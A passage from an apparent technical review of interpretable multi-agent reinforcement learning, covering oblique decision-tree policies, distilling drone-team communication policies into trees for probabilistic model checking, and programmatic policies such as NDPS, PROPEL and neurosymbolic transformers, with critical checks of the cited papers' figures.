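Another experiment compared distance measures for the clustering. Cosine distance gave a reward of 11.65. Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between entries, gave 5.67, and straight-line distance gave 3.66 and failed to reach the target. This fits the idea that the direction of the vector matters more than its length. When Chen and colleagues added errors to the clustering, the cosine version still reached the target at an error level of 0.4 but failed at 0.6.

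### Hopper

Chen and colleagues also tested RGMDT on single-agent tasks. In the hardest maze, a ten-by-ten grid with a limit of ten steps, a tree with four leaves usually finished in about five steps, while the other methods often failed. In Hopper, a more demanding task, a simulated one-legged robot has to hop forward. The table shows mean rewards with standard deviations.

| Method | 80,000 samples, 40 nodes | 80,000 samples, 64 nodes | 800,000 samples, 40 nodes | 800,000 samples, 64 nodes |
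|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGMDT | 567 ± 160 | 777 ± 150 | 467 ± 135 | 459 ± 98 |
| CART | 443 ± 153 | 449 ± 154 | 458 ± 131 | 461 ± 90 |
| Random forest | 346 ± 178 | 453 ± 135 | 456 ± 124 | 490 ± 72 |
| Extra trees | 197 ± 148 | 449 ± 119 | 441 ± 138 | 452 ± 83 |

RGMDT scored highest by a wide margin with 64 nodes and the smaller sample. But with 64 nodes and 800,000 samples, the random forest scored highest and CART was slightly ahead of RGMDT. The paper still prints RGMDT's score in that column in bold and describes the bold values as higher than all the baselines. Apart from the random forest's lead, the differences at 800,000 samples are much smaller than the standard deviations.

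RGMDT's best score fell from 777 to 459 when it had ten times as much data. Chen and colleagues interpret the results as a sign that the method works well with few samples, but that doesn't explain why more samples would lower its score. The comparison also omits the neural expert's score, so readers can't calculate the return gap, which the method is meant to limit.

### Four leaves or sixteen?

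Trees with weighted-sum tests are called oblique trees because their boundaries can be slanted. *A System for Induction of Oblique Decision Trees* reports that they can be smaller and more accurate than trees with single-feature tests. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) notes that they need fewer nodes but can be harder to interpret, especially when a test weights many features.

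Counting the numbers in each tree gives a rough comparison. An oblique tree with four leaves has three tests. If the observation has d features, each test has d weights and a threshold, so the tree contains 3(d + 1) numbers. A single-feature tree with sixteen leaves has fifteen tests, each with a feature and a threshold, so it contains 30 numbers. With two features, the oblique tree contains only 9 numbers and is clearly simpler. With nine features, both trees contain 30. With the 24 features that some agents observe in predator-prey, the oblique tree contains 75 numbers, and following one path through it takes 48 multiplications, while a path through the sixteen-leaf tree takes four comparisons.

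With two coordinates, a reader can also draw each test as a line on a map, which is impossible with 24, so oblique tests are unusually easy to read in the maze. Even so, the example tree that Chen and colleagues describe uses single-feature tests, checking whether the agent's vertical coordinate is above 0.4652 and then whether its horizontal coordinate is above 0.0125. A support vector machine would rarely give a feature a weight of exactly zero, so most of RGMDT's tests probably use more than one feature. Chen and colleagues consider trees of depth below six interpretable and cite the MAVIPER paper for support, but MAVIPER's trees have only single-feature tests.

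An experiment on apartment prices suggests that long weighted sums are hard for people to use. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, showed about 1,000 participants a model that predicted prices from either two or eight features. Only some participants could see the formula. Everyone then guessed what the model would predict for new apartments. Participants who saw the two-feature formula guessed best, while those who saw the eight-feature formula did worse than people who saw no formula. A second experiment with new participants had the same result. The participants were members of the public, and they estimated a price instead of deciding which side of a threshold an apartment fell on. An engineer with a calculator would surely do better. But if eight features are too many for most people to use, a test with 24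 features is unlikely to explain much.

Direct comparisons with trees give weaker support for the same conclusion. In *The Comprehension of Knowledge Bases as a Factor of Effectiveness*, an experiment with a decision-support program, participants rated decision trees as easier to understand than other formats, including lists of regression weights. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) compares drawings of single-feature and oblique policy trees and describes the single-feature ones as much more readable. Its oblique trees are also harder to follow because they send each observation down several paths with different probabilities.

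Single-feature trees are not always easier to interpret. *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees* (2021) used trees to study the internal features of an image-recognition network. The single-feature tree, built with CART, was impossible to interpret by hand, while an oblique tree with most of its weights at zero showed which features the network used for which class. Features inside a network often mean little individually, so splitting on them one at a time may not tell a reader much. An agent's observations, however, are usually quantities such as positions and queue lengths, which people can understand individually.

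A compromise is to limit how many features a test may combine. *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (2025) defines a family of trees whose tests use at most M features. CART is the case M = 1, and RGMDT sets no limit. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) allows tests on single features and on differences between two features. In Pong, it found that a neural policy's decision boundaries were partly parallel to the axes and partly oblique, so both kinds of test were useful. A difference is easy to interpret when the features share a unit, such as the height of the ball minus the height of the paddle.

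Longer sums can also be readable if they match a quantity that people already use. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) uses oblique trees to plan bridge maintenance. Its weighted sums resemble the health indices that summarize a bridge's condition, and each threshold works like a trigger for repairs. RGMDT's weights have no such meaning, because the support vector machine chooses them only to maximize the margin. Newer methods such as *ORCAID* (2026) still extract oblique trees from neural policies, so the question of readable weights applies beyond RGMDT. A useful test would be to limit RGMDT to differences between two features and see how much of the drop from 41.95 to 26.16 this avoids.

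## Large trees for checking the safety of drone teams

A tree too large for a person to read can still be useful if a computer can check it. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) distilled the neural policies of a drone team into trees with about 1,800 tests each. They gave the trees to a model checker, a program that calculates how likely a system is to break a stated rule. The networks still fly the drones, and the trees replace them only during the check.

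Networks are hard to check directly. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) explains that the computation that exact methods need can grow exponentially with network size. It also lists policies with memory and teams of agents as open problems, and the drone networks involve both.

### Drones that send codes

Three, five or seven drones move on a 20 × 20 grid and try to capture three fixed targets. At each step, a drone stays still or moves one cell in one of four directions. It observes 14 numbers, including its position, its velocity and the number of nearby drones, and detects a target only within two cells. The drones earn 10 points for each target and another 100 for capturing all three, and lose 1 point for each collision. An episode ends after 200 steps or when the team captures every target.

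Each drone also sends a message, one of 128 codes, to all drones within eight cells. A network turns the drone's observation into a list of numbers, finds the most similar of 128 stored lists, and sends that list's index. This design, called VQ-VIB, comes from *Towards Human-Agent Communication via the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2022).

The codes get their meanings during training. In an earlier search-and-rescue experiment with 16 codes, Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization*, found that the codes fell into four groups: target discoveries, obstacle avoidance, requests for coordination and status updates. A reader with a list of the codes' meanings can therefore interpret a test such as "did a neighbour send code 3?"

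### From recorded choices to a model checker

The procedure has four stages:

1. Compute 50 hand-made features for each situation. Fifteen are spatial, such as the distance to the nearest target. Twenty concern communication, such as the codes that neighbours sent and how many of them agree. Fifteen concern the task, such as the time left.
2. Fit one tree per drone with CART, using 100,000 recorded choices from 1,000 episodes.
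3. Translate the trees into the language of PRISM, a model checker for systems with random behaviour.
4. Check the drones pair by pair and combine the results.

The second stage is plain behavioural cloning. VIPER's weights might give smaller trees, which are quicker to check. Bastani and colleagues measured how far an observation in Pong could change before the tree's action changed. The measurement took under 3 seconds per situation for VIPER's tree and 36 to 40 seconds for DAgger's, which was about ten times as large.

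PRISM needs a finite number of states, so the third stage rewrites every test using whole numbers. A test of whether a target is within 3.5 cells becomes a test of whether the squared distance is at most 12. The two are equivalent on a grid, because squared distances are whole numbers and 3.5² is 12.25. The networks have memory. The trees instead use two features that summarise recent rewards and recent moves. Fewer than 5% of the tests use these features.

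The model also includes the trees' errors. At each leaf, the drone takes a random action other than the leaf's, with a probability equal to the leaf's error rate on held-out data. The trees choose only movements, and the paper doesn't describe how the model chooses each drone's next message.

In the fourth stage, pairs keep the calculation manageable. Two drones have about 8.8 × 10¹⁵ combinations of variables on paper, but they can reach only about 160,000. Since a collision involves two drones, the probability of any collision in the team is at most the sum of the probabilities for all the pairs:

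P(any collision) ≤ P(drones 1 and 2 collide) + P(drones 1 and 3 collide) + …

Under the union bound, the team's chance of a collision is at most the sum of the chances for each pair. Five drones form 10 pairs, so if each pair has a 0.03% chance of colliding, the team's chance is at most 0.3%. The bound holds even if collisions between different pairs are related. With three drones, PRISM could also check the whole team at once, which gave 0.10%, compared with 0.12% from adding up the pairs.

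The bound's accuracy depends on the pair probabilities, which in turn depend on what the other drones do. Farooq and Iqbal replace the other drones with random movers whose behaviour they estimate from another 1,000 rollouts. Each mover's behaviour depends only on its region of the grid, its number of neighbours and a rough distance. They report 48 combinations of these, but 16 regions, 4 neighbour levels and 3 distance ranges make 192.

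Checking took 18 minutes for three drones, 52 minutes for five and 3 hours 46 minutes for seven. The paper fits the formula 3.8 × N^2.9 minutes for N drones to these times, but the formula gives values about five to eight times as long as the reported times.

### Features, depth and fidelity

The next table shows the trees' fidelity on 20,000 held-out choices.

| Drones | Features | Maximum depth | Fidelity |
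|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Raw observation only | 15 | 78.2% |
| 5 | Raw and spatial | 15 | 89.4% |
| 5 | Raw, spatial and communication | 15 | 94.7% |
| 5 | All | 10 | 91.2% |
| 5 | All | 12 | 95.4% |
| 5 | All | 15 | 97.9% |
| 5 | All | 20 | 98.3% |
| 3 | All | 12 | 98.2% |
| 7 | All | 15 | 96.8% |

Hand-made features raised fidelity by 19.7 points at the same tree depth, partly because a single test on a feature such as distance can replace a long series of tests on coordinates. Spatial features brought the largest gain, but they were also added first, so the three groups can't be reliably ranked by their gains.

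Some features also contain information that the raw observation lacks. The most common test, with 18% of all splits, is on the distance to the nearest target, which the model calculates from the targets' true positions. A drone can detect a target only within two cells. Its network may have information about a more distant target from messages or memory, but the tree is given the true distance. This is acceptable in a model of the network, but it would be a problem if the tree had to fly the drone, because the drone might not have that distance.

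Increasing the tree depth from 10 to 15 raised fidelity by 6.7 points. Increasing it from 15 to 20 added only 0.4 points, while the number of tests per tree rose from about 1,800 to 4,200 and the check took 71% longer. Farooq and Iqbal therefore chose depth 15. Even the depth-10 trees are much deeper than the depth-4 trees HYDRAVIPER used for traffic lights.

### Why discrete messages copy better

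Farooq and Iqbal also distilled two teams whose messages are lists of 64 continuous numbers. One team uses CommNet, which averages the messages a drone receives, and the other uses TarMAC, which gives more weight to the relevant ones. PRISM can't handle continuous messages, so Farooq and Iqbal grouped similar messages into 128 clusters and gave the trees each message's cluster number.

| Team | Task success | Fidelity | Properties met, as reported | Time to check |
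|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQ-VIB | 73.8% | 97.9% | 16 of 18 | 52 min |
| TarMAC | 71.8% | 86.3% | 14 of 18 | 3 h 12 min |
| CommNet | 70.2% | 84.7% | 13 of 18 | 2 h 48 min |

The advantage over CommNet is 13.2 points, although the abstract gives 13.6. A discrete code suits a tree because one test can pick out every situation in which a neighbour sent that code. With a continuous message, the network may respond to a weighted sum of all 64 numbers, which a tree can only approximate because it tests one number at a time.

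Information lost at the edges of the clusters can't be the main cause of the gap, though the paper gives it as one cause. Trees trained on the original continuous messages did no better, with a fidelity of 85.1%, and changing the number of clusters made little difference.

Part of the gap may have nothing to do with messages. The VQ-VIB trees reached 89.4% without any communication features, which is higher than the TarMAC and CommNet trees reached with all their features. The continuous teams may depend more on their messages, or their movements may be harder to copy for some other reason. Similar success rates don't rule out the second explanation, because two policies can succeed equally often with very different rules. Removing the communication features from the TarMAC and CommNet trees too would help to separate these explanations.

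The number of codes matters less. Fidelity was 95.8% with 64 codes, 97.9% with 128 and 97.6% with 256. In all these tests, the trees only react to messages that arrive and don't choose which agents to listen to. *Neurosymbolic Transformers for Multi-Agent Communication* (2021) found that decision trees made that choice poorly.

### What 97.9% means for five drones

With five drones and a fidelity of 97.9%, all the trees match their networks in about 90% of steps (0.979⁵) if their errors are independent. Without assuming independence, the limits on joint fidelity described for IVIPER put the figure between 89.5% and 97.9%. At 90%, at least one tree disagrees with its network in about 20 steps of a full 200-step episode. With seven drones and a fidelity of 96.8%, all the trees match in only about 80% of steps, again assuming independence.

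The errors are probably not independent. Farooq and Iqbal found that 68% of the disagreements occurred when a drone had at least three others within communication range. Several trees may well be wrong at once when drones are grouped this closely. This would raise joint fidelity but also concentrate the errors where coordination matters most.

Only 7% of the disagreements occurred within two cells of another drone. The paper uses this to explain why the safety results carry over well to the networks, but the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often drones get that close. If they are that close in 1% of their steps, the trees disagree with the networks in about 15% of those steps (7% of 2.1%, divided by 1%), seven times the average. The 68% figure is hard to interpret for the same reason, since five drones that usually stay in contact may have three neighbours most of the time.

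### Which properties hold

Of the 18 properties, five are about safety, six about progress and seven about cooperation. Each sets a limit on a probability; for example, the chance of any collision during an episode must be at most 1%. Farooq and Iqbal also ran the original networks for 10,000 episodes to check whether the results held for them too. The table shows the properties for which they give figures, except for sensitivity tests.

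| Property | Requirement | Trees, in the model | Networks, in simulation | Difference (points) | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | at most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1 | ±0.09 |
| Boundary violation | at most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% | 0.3 | ±0.26 |
| Minimum separation kept | at least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% | 0.6 | ±0.29 |
| Deadlock | at most 2% | 0.8% | – | – | – |
| Team always connected | at least 90% | 94.3% | – | – | – |
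| At least one target captured | at least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% | 0.6 | ±0.25 |
| All targets captured | at least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% | 4.4 | ±0.98 |
| Coordinated capture | at least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% | 3.7 | ±0.68 |
| Drones take different roles | at least 75% | 68.8% | – | – | – |

The paper reports that 16 of the 18 properties hold. The two that fail require the drones to capture all the targets within 200 steps and to take different roles, meaning that one drone is more than twice as far from its target as another.

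At most 15 of the properties can hold, however. One property requires the team to capture at least three targets with a probability of 70% or more. There are only three targets, and every property covers the same 200 steps, so this is the same event as full capture. Its probability is 43.8%, which fails both requirements. Another property requires every episode to end, which happens after 200 steps whatever the team does. The number of properties satisfied is therefore a poor measure of how good the team is.

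The 1% limit on collisions also lacks the support the paper claims for it. Farooq and Iqbal attribute it to a circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), citing the 1983 edition. The current edition, the FAA's *Pilots’ Role in Collision Avoidance* (2022), contains no such figure. It is non-binding advice to pilots, and its advice about drones is to stay vigilant. A 1% limit may be reasonable for a simulated grid, but a real operator would hardly accept a collision in one of every hundred missions.

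### Starting positions and success rates

Two of the safety figures conflict with the stated setup, in which the drones start in cells chosen uniformly at random. With five drones, at least 19% of such starts would leave any given drone with no teammate within eight cells. The team could therefore stay connected throughout an episode at most 81% of the time, but the reported figure is 94.3%. About 17% of starts would also put two drones less than two cells apart, the paper's example of a minimum separation, yet the drones reportedly keep their separation in 97.2% of episodes. Either the drones start differently or these figures measure something else.

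The networks' reported task success of 73.8% is also hard to reconcile with the table. In the reward, mission success means capturing all the targets, which the networks did in only 48.2% of simulated episodes. Task success can't easily mean capturing two targets either, because the trees reportedly do that at least 90% of the time and the networks did better than the trees on every measure in the table. The figure also doesn't match the average share of targets captured, which would be about 79% if the networks also captured two targets 90% of the time.

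The two figures may come from different versions of the task or different evaluations. The paper doesn't define success, and neither does the earlier paper on messages, which reports 38.8% for four agents. A 73.8% success rate would meet the 70% requirement for capturing three targets, which might explain why the paper counts this property as met, but this is a guess.

### Do the results carry over to the networks?

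In Farooq and Iqbal's table, all six differences in safety between trees and networks are larger than their 95% intervals, although the paper's text says they lie within them. Random variation in the simulations is therefore unlikely to explain the differences. They are small, at 0.6 points or less, and the networks did better each time, so the trees' results somewhat understated the networks' safety on the properties compared. The comparison leaves out two of the five safety properties, deadlock and connection.

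Full capture and coordinated capture differ by about four points. On full capture, the trees' joint performance ratio is 43.8/48.2, or about 0.91, although the trees' figure comes from the model, not rollouts. A disagreement that sends a drone the wrong way in an empty area may delay a capture without causing a collision, so safety could well carry over to the trees better than performance does.

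The paper also offers a theoretical guarantee. If a tree disagrees with its network in a share ε of steps and an episode lasts H steps, then

collision probability of the network ≤ collision probability of the tree + H × ε

The idea is that the two can have different outcomes only if they disagree at least once. With H = 200 and ε = 0.021, the last term is 4.2, which is too large to bound a probability usefully because no probability exceeds 1. The term is the expected number of disagreements per drone in a full episode. A bound for five drones would have to allow for disagreements by any of them, making the term up to five times larger.

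Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge that the bound is useless at these values and rely on the simulations instead. Proving a collision rate below 1% from the trees' 0.3% would require H × ε to be at most 0.007. A single drone's tree would then need a fidelity of about 99.9965%, far higher than even the depth-20 trees achieved.

With the paper's allowance for errors in the random movers, the collision probability for seven drones could exceed the 1% limit, although the paper concludes that it stays well below. The estimated probability is 0.41%, and the paper allows an error of 0.08 percentage points for each of the 21 pairs, or 1.68 points in total, which gives a probability of up to 2.09%. With five drones and 10 pairs, the same allowance per pair gives up to 1.1%.

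This allowance may be too pessimistic. The 0.08 points are how much the whole team's collision figure changed when Farooq and Iqbal halved the data for the movers, so applying them to every pair probably overstates the error. With seven drones, the pairs' own collision probabilities are between 0.008% and 0.042%. But halving the data once doesn't establish a maximum error, so the paper has no valid worst-case bound below 1%.

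The best evidence that drones flown by the networks rarely collide is the simulation, which used no trees and found a collision rate of 0.2% ± 0.09 points. The trees allow model checking, which covers every path in the model, including rare ones that 10,000 episodes might miss, and can test new starting positions without new rollouts. Farooq and Iqbal suggest this for drones that start in a cluster. But they fitted both the trees and the movers to data from random starts, and clustered drones would begin in the crowded situations where the trees most often differ from the networks.

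### Other ways to check a team

If the tree itself were the controller, copying errors wouldn't affect the guarantee. Bastani and colleagues did this in their simplified Pong, where each check took under five seconds. Doing the same for the drones would require trees that test only what a drone can observe, and some way of choosing messages. The check would still depend on the estimated movers.

Another option is to check the networks without copying them. Farooq and Iqbal say that tools for this only handle single agents, but Gross (2025) applied one to small teams in *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking*. The tool queries the network for its action in each state the agents can reach, so there is no copying error. For three agents collecting coins on a 4 × 4 grid, it took 47 seconds to calculate that the chance of a collision was 36%. A full battle in a Pokémon game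 was too large to check within the 24-hour time limit.

*Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) presents a related method that works for networks of any size, provided the policy has no memory. The drone networks have memory, and the drones move simultaneously with only partial information, whereas that paper's agents take turns and see everything. Distillation is therefore still useful here because it turns a policy with memory into one that PRISM can handle.

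A more cautious model of the movers could also give each probability a range instead of a single value. Bacci and Parker (2022) build models of this kind in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* and obtain guarantees that hold across the whole range. Farooq and Iqbal estimate that such ranges would raise their collision figure from 0.3% to about 0.8%, but they haven't run the calculation. The ranges would account for the limited data on the movers, but not for the differences between trees and networks.

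*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes a stricter approach, limiting each agent to the actions that an agreed contract allows. The contract must ensure that every possible combination of allowed actions is safe. The method therefore relies on rules that the other agents must follow, rather than on an estimate of their behaviour from past rollouts.

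### What an auditor would read

Five trees of depth 15 contain about 9,000 tests, so nobody will read them in full. Farooq and Iqbal propose that auditors read only subtrees of 8 to 15 nodes, extracted by tracing the paths to leaves where collisions are likely. Each subtree is about the size of one of HYDRAVIPER's traffic-light trees.

A subtree from deep inside a large tree is harder to interpret than a complete tree of the same size. It applies only when all the tests above it, perhaps ten or more, have come out a certain way. An auditor who sees only the subtree knows what the drone does there but not when the rule applies. Collisions can also start with a poor decision several steps earlier, in a part of the tree that the auditor never sees, or in another drone's tree. The paper doesn't report whether auditors can find faults by reading subtrees. Because the networks fly the drones, a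 fault might exist only in the tree and not in the networks it copies, so an auditor would have to reproduce it with the networks before asking anyone to fix it.

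## Short programs that decide which agents communicate

Farooq and Iqbal's drones send messages to every teammate within range, but when bandwidth is limited, an agent has to choose which teammates to listen to. In *Neurosymbolic Transformers for Multi-Agent Communication*, Inala and colleagues use a short program to make that choice and neural networks for everything else. The program is a programmatic policy, meaning a policy written as code or as an expression in a small purpose-built language.

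### A program that drives a racing car

The first programmatic policies were for single agents. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) introduced Neurally Directed Program Search (NDPS) and used it to find a policy that drives a car in the racing simulator TORCS. The policy reads 29 sensors and sets the steering and acceleration.

Their language has two operations that use past sensor readings. *Peek* returns a sensor's reading from a chosen earlier step, and *fold* combines a sensor's last few readings, for example by adding them. A person also writes a sketch, an outline that limits which programs the search can consider. For the car, the sketch allowed programs that switch between PID controllers. These are standard controllers that respond to the current error, the sum of recent errors and how fast the error is changing.

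NDPS starts from a trained neural expert and works as follows:

1. Record the expert driving one lap.
2. Find several programs that imitate the recording well, and start from the one that earns the most reward.
3. Let the current program drive a lap, and add the situations it reaches to the collection, relabelled as in DAgger.
4. List programs with a similar structure to the current one, and tune the numbers in each to bring its outputs close to the expert's.
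5. Switch to the closest program, and repeat steps 3 to 5 until the reward stops improving.

One of the resulting programs controls acceleration with only two of the 29 sensors. If the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track, the program sets a target engine speed of 0.44 on the simulator's scale. Otherwise the target is 0.40. The rest of the program is a PID controller that moves the engine towards the target speed. Anyone who knows PID controllers can see that the car eases off the accelerator slightly when it leaves the centre line.

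The programs were slower than the network. On the easier of two tracks, a lap took the programs 61.6 seconds and the network 54.3. On the harder track, it took them 158.9 and 109.7 seconds. But without the sketch, or without the relabelling in step 3, 12 hours of search found no program that could finish a race on either track. Without the expert, the search found a slow program for the easier track and none for the harder one.

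The programs also finished four tracks they had not trained on, while the network crashed on all four. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the programs did better on new tracks because they drove more slowly. They trained new networks with a reward that put less weight on speed. Thirteen networks learned the easier track, and 76% of these finished one of its two test tracks and 69% the other. Four learned the harder track, and all four finished both of its test tracks. Much of the programs' advantage therefore seems to come from driving more slowly. However, 28 of the 45 networks never learned to complete the track they trained on.

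### Changing the expert to suit the program

NDPS copies a finished expert, which may drive in ways that no short program can reproduce. Verma, Le and colleagues (2019) addressed this in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* with PROPEL, which alternates between two steps. First, it adds a small neural correction to the current program's output and trains only the correction, by reinforcement learning. Then it searches for a new program that imitates the program and correction combined. They call the second step projection, because it returns the improved policy to a form the language can express. The expert is always the last program plus a small change, so it should be easier to copy than a network trained without regard to the language.

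PROPEL can also produce trees. The table shows the median lap time in seconds and the share of 25 training runs that ended in a crash, for three of the five tracks.

| Method | G-Track | Aalborg | Alpine-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written controller | 313, 0% | 244, 0% | 403, 0% |
| Neural network | 79, 24% | 101, 40% | no median, 92% |
| NDPS program | 108, 24% | 163, 40% | no median, 92% |
| VIPER tree | 84, 24% | 111, 40% | no median, 92% |
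| PROPEL program | 94, 4% | 147, 12% | 257, 16% |
| PROPEL tree | 78, 4% | 110, 16% | 236, 36% |

NDPS and VIPER crashed exactly as often as the network, presumably because they imitated a driver that crashes. PROPEL was much more reliable, but it started from the hand-written controller, which was slow and never crashed. When Verma and colleagues started PROPEL from neural policies instead, it also failed on several tracks. The table therefore doesn't separate the benefit of alternating from the benefit of starting with a safe controller.

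PROPEL's trees were faster than its programs on all five tracks. The programs crashed less often on the three hardest tracks and handled new tracks better.

### What a program can express

VIPER's trees have no memory, but a program can store its past actions. Suppose a car has to leave a tight parking space by moving forwards and backwards several times. Halfway along the gap, whether it should go forwards or backwards depends on which way it was already going. If the observation doesn't include the car's direction of travel, a tree can't distinguish the two cases.

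Rajabpour and colleagues describe a program with a forward mode and a reverse mode. It switches from forward to reverse when the gap in front shrinks to 0.30, and it can loop through the two modes as often as necessary. Inala explains in *Research Statement* that a program with this kind of loop can handle a tighter space than any it trained on by repeating the manoeuvre more times.

Programs can also work on a list of any length, which is the feature that matters most for teams. "Choose the nearest teammate" is one short instruction whether there are three teammates or nineteen. A tree with single-feature tests can only approximate this rule. Even if each test could compare two distances, finding the nearest of 19 teammates would take at least 18 comparisons on every path, so the tree would need at least 2¹⁸ = 262,144 leaves.

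The drawback is that programs are much harder to find than trees. CART can grow a tree one test at a time, but an unfinished program usually can't be scored. The search has to try whole programs, each with its own numbers to tune, and a small edit can change the behaviour completely. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, doesn't help much because, as Inala points out, a program has so few adjustable numbers that the method easily gets stuck.

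Recent work has reduced the number of programs the search has to try. Krishnan, Potts and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to write programs for an agent in a simple grid world. On a cleaning task, it tried 59 programs and achieved a return of 0.23, while an older search method tried 3,627 and achieved 0.16. On another task, the transformer tried 63 programs and achieved 0.66, while the older method tried 30,278 and achieved 0.80. These counts exclude the 50,000 example programs used to train the transformer.

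*Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (2026) uses a coding agent, rather than a person, to propose the sketch, and an exhaustive search to fill its gaps. Across 14 games, this combination did better than either the coding agent or the search alone.

### From soft attention to hard choices

Inala and colleagues consider teams in which every agent can see roughly where the others are, for example with a camera, but not where they are going. Agents have to exchange messages to find that out. All agents run the same policy, and training has four stages:

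1. Train a transformer policy by reinforcement learning, with every agent receiving a message from every other agent.
2. Search for a program that picks a few teammates for each agent to listen to, while changing the agents' actions as little as possible.
3. Block all messages from teammates that the program doesn't pick.
4. Retrain the transformer with the program in place.

In the first stage, each agent gives every message a positive attention weight. The weights add up to 1, and the agent acts on its own state and the weighted average of the messages. This attention is called soft because a weight can be tiny but never zero, so every agent still has to send its messages to all the others.

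In the third stage, attention becomes hard, which means the program selects the teammates whose messages an agent uses, while the network still sets their relative weights. Suppose an agent gives four messages weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the program picks the second and fourth teammates. The policy sets the other two weights to zero and rescales the remaining ones to 0.75 and 0.25 so that they add up to 1.

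### The language and the search

A program consists of K rules, and each rule picks one teammate from the list. The language has four operations:

- *filter* keeps the teammates that meet a condition.
- *map* gives each remaining teammate a score.
- *argmax* picks the teammate with the highest score.
- *random* picks one of the remaining teammates, each with the same probability.

Every rule filters the list, then picks either the highest-scoring item left or a random one. The filter conditions and scores are weighted sums of features such as positions, distances and directions, and a rule can join several conditions with "and" or "or".

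The random choice spreads the load. Suppose there are ten agents on each side, and each agent on one side needs to hear from any one agent on the other. They run the same program and see much the same scene, so a fixed rule might send all ten requests to the same agent. If each picks at random instead, the busiest agent usually gets only two or three requests, and the agents don't have to coordinate their choices.

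The search gives each program a score, added up over the steps of a rollout:

score = −(change in the agents' actions) − λ × (number of links of the busiest agent)

The first term compares the transformer's actions with and without the program's restrictions. It measures whether the program picks teammates whose messages affect what an agent does, rather than whether it reproduces the attention weights. Sent and received messages both count as links, and λ sets the penalty for communication. With λ = 0.5, a program that changes the actions by 2 and gives the busiest agent 12 links scores −2 − 6 = −8. A program that changes the actions by 3 but gives the busiest agent only 5 links scores better, at −3 − 2.5 = −5.5.

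Inala and colleagues searched for a good program using Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random search method. Each step makes a small change to the current program and keeps the change if it improves the score. The search sometimes also keeps a change that worsens the score, which helps it avoid getting stuck. They ran 10,000 steps on 300 recorded rollouts.

All 300 rollouts came from the original transformer, so the data leave out situations that arise only when agents receive fewer messages, a weakness shared with behavioural cloning. Retraining in the fourth stage partly compensates, because the network then trains with the restricted messages. All its teammates are under the same restrictions, so it also learns to work with the team it will have, which IVIPER's trees never do.

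### One program in words

In one example, two groups start on opposite sides of an area and have to swap places without colliding. The search produced this program:

1. argmax(map(−distance, filter(angle ≥ −1.85, teammates)))
2. random(filter(distance ≥ 3.41, teammates))

Under the first rule, an agent ignores teammates in a 74-degree wedge of directions and listens to the nearest of the others, which scores highest because the score is minus the distance. Under the second rule, the agent listens to a randomly chosen teammate among those at least 3.41 units away.

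Inala and colleagues explain that the first rule picks a close neighbour so that the agent avoids bumping into its own group, and the second picks someone from the other group so that the two groups can agree on their paths. The second explanation holds at the start, when only the other group is far away. But the rule depends only on distance, so when the groups meet in the middle, it will skip nearby members of the other group and may pick someone from the agent's own group instead. A reader can work this out quickly from the formula, but could not do so from a table of attention weights.

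Other programs may be less clear because their conditions may be weighted sums, as in RGMDT's trees, and some versions also multiply coordinates together. For a task with three groups, the paper explains the program with coloured maps of the area instead of formulas. The maps show that one rule picks a random agent in the direction of the goal and the other favours agents nearby.

The whole team runs one program, so a reader learns the same two rules whether there are ten agents or twenty. The tree methods give each agent its own tree, so a larger team means more trees to read.

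### Three navigation tasks

The experiments covered three tasks:

- In random-cross, up to four groups cross an area from different sides. Each group is present with a probability of 0.33.
- In random-grid, three groups move between neighbouring areas of a three-by-three grid.
- In unlabeled-goals, the agents have to divide a set of goals among themselves, with as many goals as agents.

The paper doesn't list the team sizes. The agents in its two-group example are numbered up to 19, which suggests there are 20, and its unlabeled-goals example has ten goals and therefore ten agents.

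Inala and colleagues compared the retrained policy with the full transformer and two ways of limiting communication without a program. One lets each agent listen to its nearest teammates, and the other to the teammates with the highest attention weights. All methods except the full transformer had the same limit on how many teammates an agent could listen to. Loss is the negative of the reward, so a lower loss is better. The paper reports most results as bar charts of averages over 20 random seeds, with few exact figures.

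In random-cross and random-grid, the full transformer had the lowest loss and the program came close, while its busiest agents had fewer links than those of any other method. In a team of 20, a program with two rules has each agent receive 2 messages per step instead of 19, which cuts the team's total from 380 to 40. Choosing the teammates with the highest attention weights gives the same total, but many agents then listen to the same few teammates, which must send far more messages than the rest.

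Agents that listened only to their nearest teammates did worse in these two tasks. In random-cross, agents need a complicated detour when all four groups are present, but they can go straight ahead when only one is. An agent that listens only to its nearest teammates can't tell which case it is in, so it always takes the detour.

The program's advantage was smaller in unlabeled-goals. Its loss was about the same as when agents communicated with their nearest teammates and slightly worse than the full transformer's, although its busiest agent had fewer links. Inala and colleagues point out that the loss was much lower than the 4.13 of a team without communication, but that baseline is easy to beat. The loss is roughly the number of goals that no agent is heading for, and ten agents that each picked a goal at random would miss about 3.5.

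Further tests show which parts of the method matter:

- Without retraining, the loss was clearly worse, so the network does need to adapt to the program.
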